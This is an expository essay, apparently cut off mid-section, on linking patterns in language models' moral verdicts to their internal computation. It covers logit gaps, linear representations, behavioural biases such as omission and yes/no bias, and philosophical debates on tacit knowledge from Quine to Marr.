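# Linking patterns in language model outputs to the computation inside the model

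## How a language model turns a prompt into a verdict

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes a score for every word or word fragment that could come next. Its answers follow regular patterns, which anyone can chart without looking inside the model by changing the text and recording how the answer changes. Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain such patterns by the computation between the text and the scores. Moral judgement suits this research because a verdict can be a single word, and a writer can describe the same event in kinder or harsher language.

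Suppose a model receives the sentence "A thief smashed his way into a pharmacy and made off with medicine for his daughter", then the question "Was this justified?", and answers No. When a second prompt describes the same break-in as "A desperate father broke into a pharmacy to get medicine for his daughter", the model answers Yes. This example is invented, but in *Decoded but Unused*, Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) found a shift of this kind in every chat model they tested.

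In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, Millière and Buckner (2024) call for explanations of a model's behaviour that identify which parts of the system take part, how those parts affect one another, and how their organisation produces the behaviour. With such an explanation, a researcher also knows what to alter inside the model to change its answer. Saying "the model favours sympathetic descriptions" only restates the pattern, and "the model predicts the next word" is true of everything a language model does. Millière and Buckner call this sort of answer the Re-description Fallacy.

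At least two mechanisms could explain the pharmacy case. Words like "thief" and "desperate" might change the scores for Yes and No at the very end, while the rest of the computation stays much the same for both prompts. Or the network might detect the sympathetic tone early, and later stages might use it to build the verdict. The two can't be told apart from the outputs alone, but they would involve different computation in the middle of the network, which is why Konrad and colleagues looked there.

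A component can clearly affect a model's answer and still be hard to interpret. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) uses the prompt "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally", which a model might continue with "justified" or "wrong". A component that shifts the model towards one of these words could be responding to the moral content, to any judgement of conduct, including rudeness and recklessness, or just to the word "morally". Distinguishing these possibilities requires prompts that vary one of them at a time.

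### From tokens to scores

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network built from a stack of similar layers. The program first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. The list has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. Each token position then carries a running vector, called the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. The numbers at one layer and one position are called an activation. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) compare the residual stream to a communication channel in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. It does no processing itself, and whatever one layer adds stays available to later layers unless something removes it.

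A layer contains attention heads and a feed-forward block. Attention heads move information between positions. At position $i$, a head computes a weight $a_{ij}$ for every position $j$ up to and including $i$, with the weights summing to 1, and then adds this to the stream:

$$\text{head output at } i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}$$

Here $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$, and the matrix $W_{OV}$ determines what information the head moves from that position. Information moves between positions only through attention, so if "desperate" near the start of the prompt affects the answer at the end, attention heads must have carried its influence forward, perhaps through intermediate positions.

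The feed-forward block works on one position at a time and consists of many neurons. Each neuron measures how well the current stream matches a pattern stored in its input weights, passes the result through a non-linear function, and adds a fixed output vector scaled by the result. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) writes a layer's computation as two additions to the stream, first the output of the heads and then the output of the feed-forward block.

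After the last layer, the model rescales the vector at the final position and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing the result by the sum of all the exponentials.

### The logit gap

For a Yes/No question, we can ignore nearly all of the vocabulary and look at the logit gap, which is the score for Yes minus the score for No at the final position. Suppose the "thief" prompt gives Yes 11.0 and No 13.0, a gap of −2, and the "desperate father" prompt gives Yes 12.5 and No 11.5, a gap of +1. The retelling raises the gap by 3. Since a gap of $g$ makes Yes $e^g$ times as probable as No, Yes rises from about 12% to about 73% of the two words' combined probability.

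The gap can change without changing the answer. If the retelling had moved the gap from −6 to −3, the model would most likely have answered No both times, and a tally of answers would not have shown the change.

It also breaks down into parts. Every component adds its output to the residual stream, and the last step is a matrix multiplication, so Ferrando and colleagues can write each logit as a total of separate contributions from the heads, the feed-forward blocks and the original token vector. Continuing with invented numbers:

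| Contribution to the gap | "Thief" | "Desperate father" | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attention head | −0.8 | +2.0 | +2.8 |
| One feed-forward block | −0.8 | −0.7 | +0.1 |
| Everything else | −0.4 | −0.3 | +0.1 |
| Logit gap | −2.0 | +1.0 | +3.0 |

The table includes only what each part adds directly to the final scores, so it doesn't show that the judgement happens in that one head. The head may be relaying something that earlier layers computed. A smaller problem is that the contributions add up exactly only if we hold the scale fixed, because the rescaling before the unembedding depends on the whole vector.

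The gap also reflects things other than the model's moral verdict. A model can favor the word Yes whatever the question, so *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) treats word, position and verdict as separate ingredients of a Yes/No answer. Comparing two tellings of the same story cancels a bias towards one word only if that bias doesn't change with the wording.

### Concepts as directions

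To find a concept such as "sympathetic tone" in the residual stream, researchers look for a direction, which is a vector in activation space that they take to stand for the concept. The concept probably doesn't correspond to a single entry in the stream's list of numbers. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the entire stream, and every matrix that interacts with it, without changing the model's behaviour, so there is no special reason to expect the seventeenth number, for example, to mean anything. Neurons are different, because the non-linear function acts on each one separately.

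The idea of representing a concept as a direction is older than transformers. In earlier word-vector models, subtracting the vector for "queen" from "king" gave roughly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "man", as if a single direction represented gender. Researchers now usually find a direction by taking two sets of prompts that differ in the concept, averaging the model's activations for each set, and subtracting one average from the other. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to build directions for several kinds of moral concern.

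Two measurements do most of the work. The dot product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The cosine divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors, which leaves a number between −1 and 1 that depends only on the angle:

$$a \cdot b = a_1b_1 + a_2b_2 + \dots \qquad \cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

In a simplified example, the residual stream has two entries. Activations average (4, 5) for sympathetic prompts and (1, 1) for condemning prompts, so the framing direction is (3, 4), with length 5. The judgement direction is the unembedding column for Yes minus the column for No, which in this example is (2, 0), with length 2. If we ignore the rescaling, the logit gap is the dot product of the final activation with the judgement direction. The dot product of the framing and judgement directions is 3 × 2 + 4 × 0 = 6, so moving from the average condemning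 activation to the average sympathetic one raises the gap by 6. The cosine of the angle between the two directions is 6 / (5 × 2) = 0.6, so the angle is about 53 degrees.

If sympathetic prompts instead averaged (1, 5), the framing direction would be (0, 4) and its cosine with the judgement direction would be 0. An observer could still tell the two kinds of prompt apart from their activations, but at the final layer the difference would not change the gap. At an earlier layer it might, because later layers could convert the difference into one that affects the gap.

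In a space of 2,500 dimensions, a cosine of 0.3 can be well above chance, because two random directions typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. A two-dimensional picture is misleading here because it makes a cosine of 0.3 look weak.

### The linear representation hypothesis

All of this assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which says that neural networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) expresses it as a formula in which an activation is the sum of one vector for each concept present. The strong version of the hypothesis, that every feature a network uses is a direction, looks false. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects counterexamples, including days of the week and months of the year, which some models arrange in a circle.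 The weak version, that some features are directions, is much more likely to be true, but it is nearly impossible to refute because it allows for features that are not directions.

How the researcher describes the concept matters too. One experiment in the survey used a small model that other researchers had trained on move records from Othello games. Linear classifiers were only 62 to 75% accurate at telling whether a square held a black or a white piece, but the same kind of classifier was 99% accurate at telling "my piece" from "your piece". The first result alone might have suggested that the model had no linear representation of the board.

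Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of this sort is definite only if it specifies a model, a layer, a feature and a dataset. They count 447 new papers that used the hypothesis's name in 2025, up from 11 in 2023, and many of these cite it to justify their tools without testing it in their own setting. Finding a direction for gender in the last layer of one model is weak evidence that there is a direction for sympathy in the middle of another. It seems best to treat linearity as a working assumption and test it again for each concept.

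### Base and instruction-tuned models

Developers train a language model in stages. The first stage produces a base model, which has learned only to predict text. Further training on answering questions and assisting users turns it into an instruction-tuned model, the kind behind a chat product. Many developers release both, and comparing them is a useful natural experiment because they share an architecture, a way of cutting text into tokens, a training corpus and the random seed of the original training run. Two unrelated models would differ in all of these. If the pharmacy retelling changes the gap in one model of the pair and not in the other, the further training must be responsible.

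Further training combines several procedures, so comparing a matched pair of models cannot show which of them mattered. A base model may also respond to "Was this justified?" with another question, as if continuing a page of exam questions. A flat logit gap could then mean either that the framing does not affect the verdict or that the prompt never elicited one. Liga and colleagues partly avoid this problem by giving both versions unfinished sentences to complete, which suits a base model, but they therefore study the tuned model outside its usual chat format.

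### Moral Foundations Theory

The pharmacy case involves a single scale, from unjustified to justified. Studies of several moral concepts at once need a list of them, and Yu and colleagues take theirs from Moral Foundations Theory, an account of human moral psychology in which moral judgement draws on five concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity (or purity). Some versions add liberty as a sixth. Care and fairness form an "individualizing" group, which *Moral Foundations Predict Religious Orientations in New Zealand* defines by the treatment of persons and their rights. The other three form a "binding" group, which concerns what people owe to their communities. If a model's activations mirror the theory, those for care should be closer to those for fairness than to those for authority.

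The main rival to moral foundations theory denies that there are separate foundations. In *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, Schein and Gray (2017) argue that people make moral judgements using one template, an agent who harms a vulnerable victim, and disagree because they perceive harm differently. Yu and colleagues treat separable directions inside a model as support for the pluralist side. That inference looks shaky, because Schein and Gray also accept a variety of moral values, and a model trained on human writing could represent "betrayal" and "cruelty" separately because people write about them differently.

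### Four claims about one pattern

In the pharmacy example, a researcher who says that a model "responds to sympathetic framing" could be making any of four claims. Each claim requires different evidence, and establishing one does not establish the next.

1. A rule fits the outputs when it correctly predicts how the logit gap moves as the wording changes, whatever happens inside the model.
2. Information is encoded when someone can decode it from the activations, for instance by telling from the residual stream alone which version of the story the model received.
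3. The model uses encoded information when changing that information inside the network changes the output in the way the hypothesis predicts.
4. The model implements the rule when its internal states stand in the same causal relations to one another, and to the answer, as the rule's own variables do.

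## Finding a pattern in a model's outputs

A behavioural pattern is a consistent relation between changes in a model's input and changes in its output. A single case like the pharmacy retelling isn't enough to establish a pattern, because the shift could be due to chance.

### Minimal pairs

A minimal pair is two prompts that differ in only one respect. Liga and colleagues give the example of "Comforting a crying child at the playground" and "Mocking a crying child at the playground". Only the verb changes, so any difference in the logit gap must come from the verb.

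The pharmacy pair is less well controlled because its two versions differ in implied facts as well as tone. "Smashed" implies damage, and "desperate" suggests that the father had no other way to get the medicine. Both facts bear on whether the break-in was justified, so a model whose verdict shifts may be responding to them rather than to the tone. A better pair would state the damage and the lack of alternatives in both versions.

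A researcher who tries many pairs and keeps the ones that work will seem to find a pattern even if none exists. Liga and colleagues guarded against this by writing down their hypotheses and planned analyses before they ran any model on their new pairs. Annotators who never saw a model's output then decided which pairs to keep. Another safeguard is to form the hypothesis using some of the stories and check whether it predicts the direction of the shift in the rest.

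For each pair, the researcher subtracts one gap from the other and averages the differences. Subtracting helps because stories usually vary much more than tellings do. If a model gives a murder a gap of −8 and a white lie a gap of +2, a framing effect of 1 is hard to see until we compare each story with itself. Suppose that 40 pairs shift by 1.2 on average, with a standard deviation of 2.0. The standard error is 2.0/√40, or about 0.32, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.6 to 1.8. The interval excludes zero, so chance variation among the stories is unlikely to explain the shift.

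The sample size here is 40, the number of stories. Running each pair a thousand times would show precisely how the model treats those 40 stories, but it would give little evidence about how the model treats other stories. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* draws on 1.35 million calls to ten models, but it computes its confidence intervals by resampling the dilemmas, and each comparison has at most eighteen dilemmas.

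### Option order and the word "no"

Answers also depend on details with no moral content. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated an earlier experiment about which people a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail. With Llama 2 7B, a small chat model from 2023, they reproduced the original results almost exactly. When they renamed the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", the model nearly always chose (B) or gave no valid answer, and almost all of its apparent preferences reversed. The original dataset also spread attributes such as age unevenly across the two labels, so a habit of picking one label could look like a preference about people.

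The usual remedy is to ask every question in both orders and average the results. A similar reversal separates a verdict from the word that expresses it. Suppose a model endorses an action 30% of the time when endorsing it takes a Yes ("Do you approve?") and 90% of the time when endorsing it takes a No ("Do you oppose?"). If we call these probabilities $p_+$ and $p_-$, the method in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias* gives

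$$z = p_+ + p_- - 1 \qquad b = p_+ - p_-$$

The model's stance, $z$, is +0.2, a mild lean towards the action. Its bias, $b$, is −0.6, a strong pull towards the word No. Someone who asked only one of the two questions would have reported a confident verdict that depended on which question they asked. The wording can also shift the answer, so the study poses each dilemma in twelve matched pairs of forms.

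Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning turned off had a bias of −0.91, close to the maximum magnitude of 1. Of this, −0.70 came from the word and −0.21 from the order of the options on the page. GPT-5.6-Luna, also without reasoning, scored only −0.08, so it would have passed an audit that used only this test. But when the neutral labels A and B replaced Yes and No, it favoured the affirmative verdict by 0.42 (95% interval 0.27 to 0.58), whichever label stood for it.

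Researchers can measure a model's stance despite these biases. When the models stated their decisions in their own words and a second model classified them, classifiers from two families agreed on 99.3% of the responses. The median correlation between the results and the models' graded ratings of the same actions was 0.87.

### Omission bias

People tend to judge a harmful act more harshly than an equally harmful failure to act, which psychologists call omission bias. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, tested whether language models share this bias. They gave 22 dilemmas to several models and to a representative sample of 285 Americans, and the models favoured inaction more strongly than the people did. In a second study, with 490 people, every model except GPT-4o also tended to answer No even when a rephrased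 question made No stand for the opposite choice, a tendency the human participants did not show. The evidence suggests that both biases come from the training that turns a base model into a chatbot.

Only 13 of their dilemmas came in paired versions. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) has 218 pairs. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer and a friend is able to put it down humanely. In the action version, the friend waits for instructions, and the question is whether to have the deer put down. In the omission version, the friend will put the deer down unless someone intervenes, and the question is whether to stop them. A model that chooses by outcome should answer Yes to one question and No to the other. If it answers No to both, it has chosen inaction each time, even though the deer suffers in one case and dies quickly in the other.

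| Model | Inaction in both versions | Action in both versions | Same outcome in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% | 81.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 73.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |

The larger model had less omission bias in each of the three families where the study compared two sizes. Gemini 2.0 Flash has a good score in the first column, but it often intervened in both versions, which is just as inconsistent.

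These rates come from unusually hard cases. The researchers kept only scenarios on which simulated adherents of different moral theories disagreed, which raised the average rate of omission bias across the eight main models from 17% in a random draw to 30%. Also, the answer that means inaction is always "No", so a model biased towards that word would appear to have an omission bias. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is biased towards "No" in at least one configuration. Adding questions where "Yes" means inaction, such as "Will you let your friend carry on?", would help to separate the two biases.

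Lee, Song and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias by changing the instructions. Asking models to state a moral principle before answering lowered the average rate from 30% to 21%, and ordinary step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 14%. Asking them to imagine the mirror-image case raised it to 57%. Some of the improvement was not real, because step-by-step reasoning also made models act in both versions more often, up from 6% to 14%.

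### Wording and the narrator

An edit to a prompt has a detectable effect only if it changes more verdicts than rerunning the same prompt does. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) makes this comparison using stories of personal conflict, where the model decides who was at fault. Repeating a run changed the verdict 4 to 13% of the time. Surface edits changed 7.5% of verdicts and cues meant to persuade the model changed 10.8%, both within that range. Retelling the story from another point of view changed 24.3%, so who tells the story affects the verdict.

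That response isn't necessarily a mistake, because a narrator has reasons to leave things out and a careful human judge might also discount a first-person account. One of the study's examples fits this reading. When the researchers replaced a closing question about whether the narrator was in the wrong with "I don't think I did anything wrong here," three of the four models switched from blaming nobody to blaming the narrator. If the models simply went along with the user, the change should have helped the narrator.

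### Preference scores

Many studies ask a model to choose between two outcomes, and then summarise its choices by giving each outcome a score. The best-known scoring system is Elo, which chess organisations use to rate players. If outcomes A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the predicted probability that the model chooses A is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Suppose A has a rating of 1600 and B has 1500. The exponent is −100/400 = −0.25, and 10 to that power is about 0.56, so the model should choose A in 1/(1 + 0.56), or about 64%, of trials. If a third outcome, C, has a rating of 1400, the formula predicts that the model will choose A over C 76% of the time, even if it was never asked to compare them. The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 100 points to every rating doesn't change its predictions.

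*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) starts from the Bradley–Terry model, which is the Elo formula in different units. Bradley–Terry uses powers of $e$ instead of powers of 10, as the softmax does, so a logit gap of 1 between two answers corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, applied a similar method to 23 models and 500 outcomes, ranging from "You receive a pet parrot" to AIs gaining the right to own property. They asked each question with the two outcomes in both orders and fitted a bell curve of possible values to each outcome. The fit was better for more capable models. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled sets of three outcomes formed a cycle, where the model chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. The researchers concluded that coherent value systems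 emerge in language models as they grow.

The scores also implied that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, though the model may deny any such preference when asked directly. Mazeika and colleagues estimated this ratio from curves they fitted to many separate choices, so it depends on the assumption that a single set of scores explains all of them.

Several experiments from 2026 cast doubt on that assumption. Chawla and colleagues tested seven open-weight models on comparisons of jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and atomic half-lives. In a dilemma about whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. Random noise around a single ranking could not explain how often such cycles occurred, even when the researchers held the prompt and option order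 fixed. A mixture of several rankings often predicted the choices better. Describing the choices in the moral dilemmas took the equivalent of almost four rankings for GPT-OSS 20B, between two and three for human respondents, and only one for Gemma 4 31B. Chawla and colleagues say only that models behave as if they had several rankings, and make no claim about the mechanism.

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took statements from Mazeika and colleagues' list and made each one better or worse in seven steps. A model should be at least as likely to choose an improved version of an outcome over a given alternative as it was to choose the original. GPT-5.4 met this standard on only 41% of the seven-step sequences without reasoning and 59% with it. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better, at 54% and 74%. The test is strict because one small dip fails a whole sequence, but the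 failures are too common to dismiss.

Models can also be inconsistent about amounts. If a person would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another, they should accept about $10 to swap the first for the second. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) asked models to make such judgements about other people's preferences and found that no single utility function could reproduce the answers.

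A pattern that fits one kind of output very well may not extend to another. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted scores for outcomes that predicted 94.4% of held-out choices across seven models. They then gave the models writing tasks and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Blind judges preferred the work done for a high-scoring outcome 51.2% of the time (95% interval 48.7 to 53.6), which is indistinguishable from chance. Simply urging the models to do well produced the better piece 76.8% of the time, so the models could improve their writing and the judges could detect the improvement.

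Mazeika and colleagues found some transfer beyond forced choices. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-scoring option more than 60% of the time. But the models were still being asked to choose an outcome. The scores summarize many choices with one number per outcome. They don't show that the model pursues those outcomes in other tasks, or what computation produces the choices. To learn whether an internal state such as an emotion direction influences a preference, researchers have to change that state and check whether the model chooses differently.

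### The facsimile problem

Moral verdicts raise a further difficulty because a model's training data contains so many of them. *A moral Turing test* reports that two GPT-3.5 models reproduced a human pattern in which people more readily accept sacrificing one person to save several when the harm is impersonal, as in diverting a trolley, than when they must push someone to their death. Philosophers and psychologists have discussed these two cases for decades, so a model could learn the pattern from their writing without weighing the harms.

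A model may imitate moral reasoning without engaging in it. Haas, Bridgers and colleagues (2026) call this the facsimile problem in *A Roadmap for Evaluating Moral Competence in Large Language Models*, published in *Nature*. They recommend combining adversarial and confirmatory tests.

An adversarial test is designed to make an imitation fail. Stanford's *Moral evaluations*, a set of course notes on the paper, illustrates this with two chess positions that look almost identical but differ by one pawn move that reverses the tactics. A moral equivalent would be a story about a father who breaks into a pharmacy for his daughter's medicine a week after she has recovered. If the model had learned only that stories about medicine for sick children usually end in "justified", it would still answer Yes.

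A confirmatory test looks for positive signs of competence. If a model weighs need against harm, its logit gap should rise as the daughter's illness gets worse and fall as the break-in injures more people, even in unfamiliar stories. Ajayi and colleagues designed their seven-step sequences to measure coherence, but the sequences could also serve as a confirmatory test.

In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral competence of language models. All but one scored the models' verdicts, and 52 compared the verdicts with a reference answer, often the judgements of crowd workers. Only 28 checked whether a model was consistent across similar cases or repeated questions. Almost all used scenarios in which the morally relevant facts had already been picked out, which Snoswell and colleagues liken to doing 99% of the work for the model.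 33 papers asked models to justify their verdicts, but none investigated whether the justification was the actual basis for the verdict.

Better tests would help, but each one rules out only the shortcuts that its designer thought of. Two different rules can give the same verdicts on every prompt anyone has tried and different ones on the next. This matters little to someone who needs verdicts only on cases very like the tested ones, but more for decisions such as allocating organ transplants. The University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of the paper's co-authors works, uses that example to explain why competence is worth establishing.

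The Stanford notes raise the objection that we could not prove human moral competence to this standard either, since we judge other people by what they say and do. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* takes a similar approach to models. It argues that current systems probably reason about morality better than the median person, and that the best way to see this is to ask one a hard question. The models' answers may be that good, but we have reason to expect that other people reach their answers roughly as we do, since they have the same kind of brain. A language model learned from human answers, so it could sound like a thoughtful person whether it reasons or imitates.

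## Fitting a rule and computing it

Two rules can give the same verdict in every case and still describe different computations. Philosophers of language faced this problem when they asked whether the rules in a grammar book are also rules in a speaker's head. Their arguments also apply to moral verdicts, because a researcher again starts with a rule that matches the judgements and asks whether anything inside the system works that way.

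### Quine's schoolboys

Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, imagined two grammars of English, an old-fashioned one modelled on Latin and a streamlined one by the linguist Otto Jespersen. The two are extensionally equivalent, meaning they count exactly the same strings of words as English sentences. Boys at one Danish school learn English from the first grammar, boys at another learn from the second, and all end up sounding alike. Both grammars fit the speech of all the boys, in that they describe it correctly, but each guides only the boys who learned it.

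Quine held that a rule guides someone only if they know it and can state it. This would be a poor test for a language model, which can state almost any moral rule on request, whether or not the rule affects its verdicts.

Noam Chomsky, whose linguistics Quine was criticizing, believed in something between fitting a rule and being guided by one. Native speakers can't state the rules of English, but on his view they implicitly have one particular set of rules in mind. Suppose one grammar divides the sentence ABC into AB and C, while an equivalent grammar divides it into A and BC. On Chomsky's view, at most one of them is right. Quine asked what evidence could settle this, since speakers accept the same sentences either way. He thought the evidence might come from speakers' other dispositions, such as which transformations of a sentence they will accept.

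Chomsky replied that a grammar is a scientific theory like any other, so good evidence for the grammar is good evidence that its rules are real. In *Knowledge of Language* (1986) he added that this evidence can come from other languages. Any child can learn any language, so facts about Japanese are evidence about what all children bring to language learning, and therefore about which grammar an English speaker has acquired. King (2019), in *Quine and Chomsky*, disputes the general view that Chomsky's replies were adequate. Quine had allowed that further evidence might separate equivalent grammars, so he and Chomsky disagreed less than their quarrel suggests. But a grammar's success in describing English sentences supports a claim about minds only if the grammar is a theory of minds.

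In "Linguistics is Not Psychology", a chapter of *Epistemology of Language* (Barber, 2003), Michael Devitt separates structure rules, which characterise a system's outputs, from processing rules, which govern how the system produces them. For example, a returning honeybee dances on the honeycomb, and the angle between its waggling run and the vertical equals the angle between the directions of the food and the sun. Scientists worked out this structure rule decades before Devitt wrote, when they did not yet know how the bee produced the dance. We can conclude only that the bee's processing respects the rule, meaning that it produces dances that obey it, and it might do so without comparing any angles. Devitt thinks a grammar supports only the same conclusion about speakers, and that any stronger claim needs separate psychological evidence.

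Slezak objects in *Linguistic Explanation and ‘Psychological Reality’* that Chomsky rejects the claim Devitt attributes to him, that speakers have propositional attitudes towards inner statements of the rules. Slezak draws a comparison with Descartes's theory of depth perception, in which the mind finds an object's distance by implicit triangulation from the positions of the two eyes. A visual system could do that calculation without containing any statement of geometry. This seems right, but Devitt's distinction is still needed, because a visual system could instead store a long list of eye positions and their corresponding distances, and accurate judgements of distance would not show which method it used.

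### A hundred states or twenty

In "Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge" (1981), Gareth Evans described evidence of the kind Quine had demanded. He imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates, such as "is bald". Each sentence joins one name to one predicate, so there are 100 sentences. One theory of this language has 100 axioms, each of which gives the meaning of a whole sentence. Another has 21 axioms. Twenty give the meanings of the individual names and predicates, and the last combines them by making a sentence true if its predicate applies to the thing named. The two theories assign the same meaning to every sentence.

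Evans read each theory as a claim about what causes a speaker to understand. On this reading, as Wright (1986) explains in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, the first theory implies that the speaker has 100 separate inner states, and the second implies 20, one for each word. Under the second theory, understanding each sentence depends on two states, and each state contributes to understanding ten sentences.

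This leads to different predictions about learning. A speaker with 20 states who understands "John is bald", "John is happy" and "Harry is bald" should understand "Harry is happy" on first hearing it. A speaker with 100 states would have to learn it separately.

The theories also predict different losses after an injury. If the injury destroys the state for "John", the speaker with 20 states loses all ten sentences about John. The speaker with 100 states could lose any one sentence and keep the rest.

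Evans called these states tacit knowledge, but he did not think they were beliefs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* explains why with the example of Susie, who believes that a pot of soup contains cyanide. She might refuse the soup, warn her friends about it or serve it to her enemies, depending on what else she believes and wants. The state for "is bald" is used only in understanding sentences. Evans's approach suits language models because we can look for shared causes without first deciding whether a model believes anything.

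Wright objected that even if the evidence concerns shared causes, we could keep the 100-axiom theory and add that a single brain state takes part in understanding every sentence about John. We would not have to describe that state in terms of meaning. He also noticed that Evans had 20 states for 21 axioms, with none for the rule of combination. This is less of a problem for a machine, where the rule could lie in how the parts connect. Wright suggested treating a theory of meaning like a program for a device that homes as pigeons do. The items of information in such a program need not match physical states one to one.

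Martin Davies refined Evans's account by comparing the theory with 21 axioms, which has a separate rule for combining names and predicates, with one that has 20 and builds the rule into each predicate's axiom. Patterns of learning and loss that distinguish 100 states from 20 do not distinguish these two theories. Davies's 1987 paper, subtitled "Can a 5% Difference Matter?", distinguishes them by how speakers would revise their understanding. If speakers found that they had misunderstood what joining a name to a predicate does, those with a separate rule could correct all 100 sentences with one change, while those without it would need ten, one for each predicate. The general requirement that a theory's structure should mirror the speaker's causal structure is called the mirror constraint. *Tacit Knowledge* (1997) defends it and argues that Wright's alternative presupposes it.

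Davies had another reason to look at revision. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020) retells his story of a speaker who stores all 100 sentence meanings separately, in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells. The cells' nutrient supply is arranged so that a failure wipes out every sentence containing a particular word. This speaker therefore loses the same sentences as a speaker with 20 states would. Revision would distinguish the two, because correcting the first speaker's entry for "John is bald" would leave the other nine sentences about John unchanged. The essay raises the possibility of a similar trick for revision, which Davies's account doesn't seem to exclude. The worry is practical for neural networks, where training a model on one sentence can change its responses to others simply because they share words.

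Budding (2025) argues in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* that language models can meet Davies's central condition, which is that inputs and outputs with a common pattern must have a common cause inside the system. Davies himself doubted that neural networks could meet it. The word "coffee" produces different activations in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so there may be no shared activation for a common mechanism to respond to. Budding answers that the activations only need to be close together. Her main evidence is an experiment in which Meng and colleagues edited a model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in a different city. The change carried over to paraphrases, whereas a model that had memorised a separate answer for each wording should have changed its answer only for the edited wording.

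Budding calls this evidence preliminary. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) gives another reason for caution, citing later work on the same kind of editing which found that locating a component that carries a fact does not guarantee that editing the component will change the fact. A successful edit suggests that the paraphrases share some cause, but it doesn't establish that the researchers understand what that cause does.

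### Block's machine and Marr's levels

In 1968 the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that we can infer mechanism directly from behaviour. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he reasoned that if a machine following certain instructions perfectly simulates the way a person ties shoes, we may infer that the person tacitly knows those instructions, because similar effects have similar causes.

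Ned Block's "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981) gives a counterexample: a machine that can hold any typed conversation up to a fixed length. Its programmers have listed every sensible conversation of that length in advance. At each turn, the machine finds a listed conversation that starts with exactly what the two parties have typed so far and prints the next line. Its replies are as sensible as the programmers could make them, but Block thought the machine was not intelligent.

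The machine matches an intelligent speaker on every conversation within the limit, including those nobody will ever have. Testing more cases is therefore not enough, because even a complete record of inputs and outputs would not determine which process produced the outputs.

No real language model could be a table of this kind. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible prompts of 100 tokens, while a model with a trillion weights has only $10^{12}$ numbers to store what it has learned. Most of the prompts are gibberish, but the sensible ones would still vastly outnumber the weights. A model could, however, recall stored answers to famous dilemmas and handle the rest some other way. Good verdicts on new stories are therefore evidence against pure lookup, but not for any particular rule.

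The neuroscientist David Marr described systems at three levels: the function a system computes and why, the representations and steps it uses, and the physical parts that carry out those steps. A shop till, for example, computes sums. It might represent numbers in decimal or binary, and it might be built from gears or transistors. Block's machine and a human speaker can match at the first level but differ at the second. A rule that fits a model's moral verdicts describes the model at the first level.

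Vilas and colleagues complain that many interpretability studies skip the second level. These studies find a component that affects the behaviour and treat its location as the explanation, without working out what the component does. Similarly, neuroscientists knew for a long time which brain circuits helped process speech, but they understood the circuits' functions better only after someone proposed the computational steps involved.

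### Two programs for four moral cases

Suppose a model judges four cases in which Ann either taps Ben on the shoulder or punches him, with or without his consent. The model says "wrong" only for the punch without consent. Its verdicts fit the rule that an act is wrong if it does harm and the person affected has not consented.

At least two programs would give these verdicts. The first sets one internal variable for harm and another for consent, then combines them. The second identifies which of the four cases it is reading by a number from 1 to 4, then looks up the verdict stored for that number.

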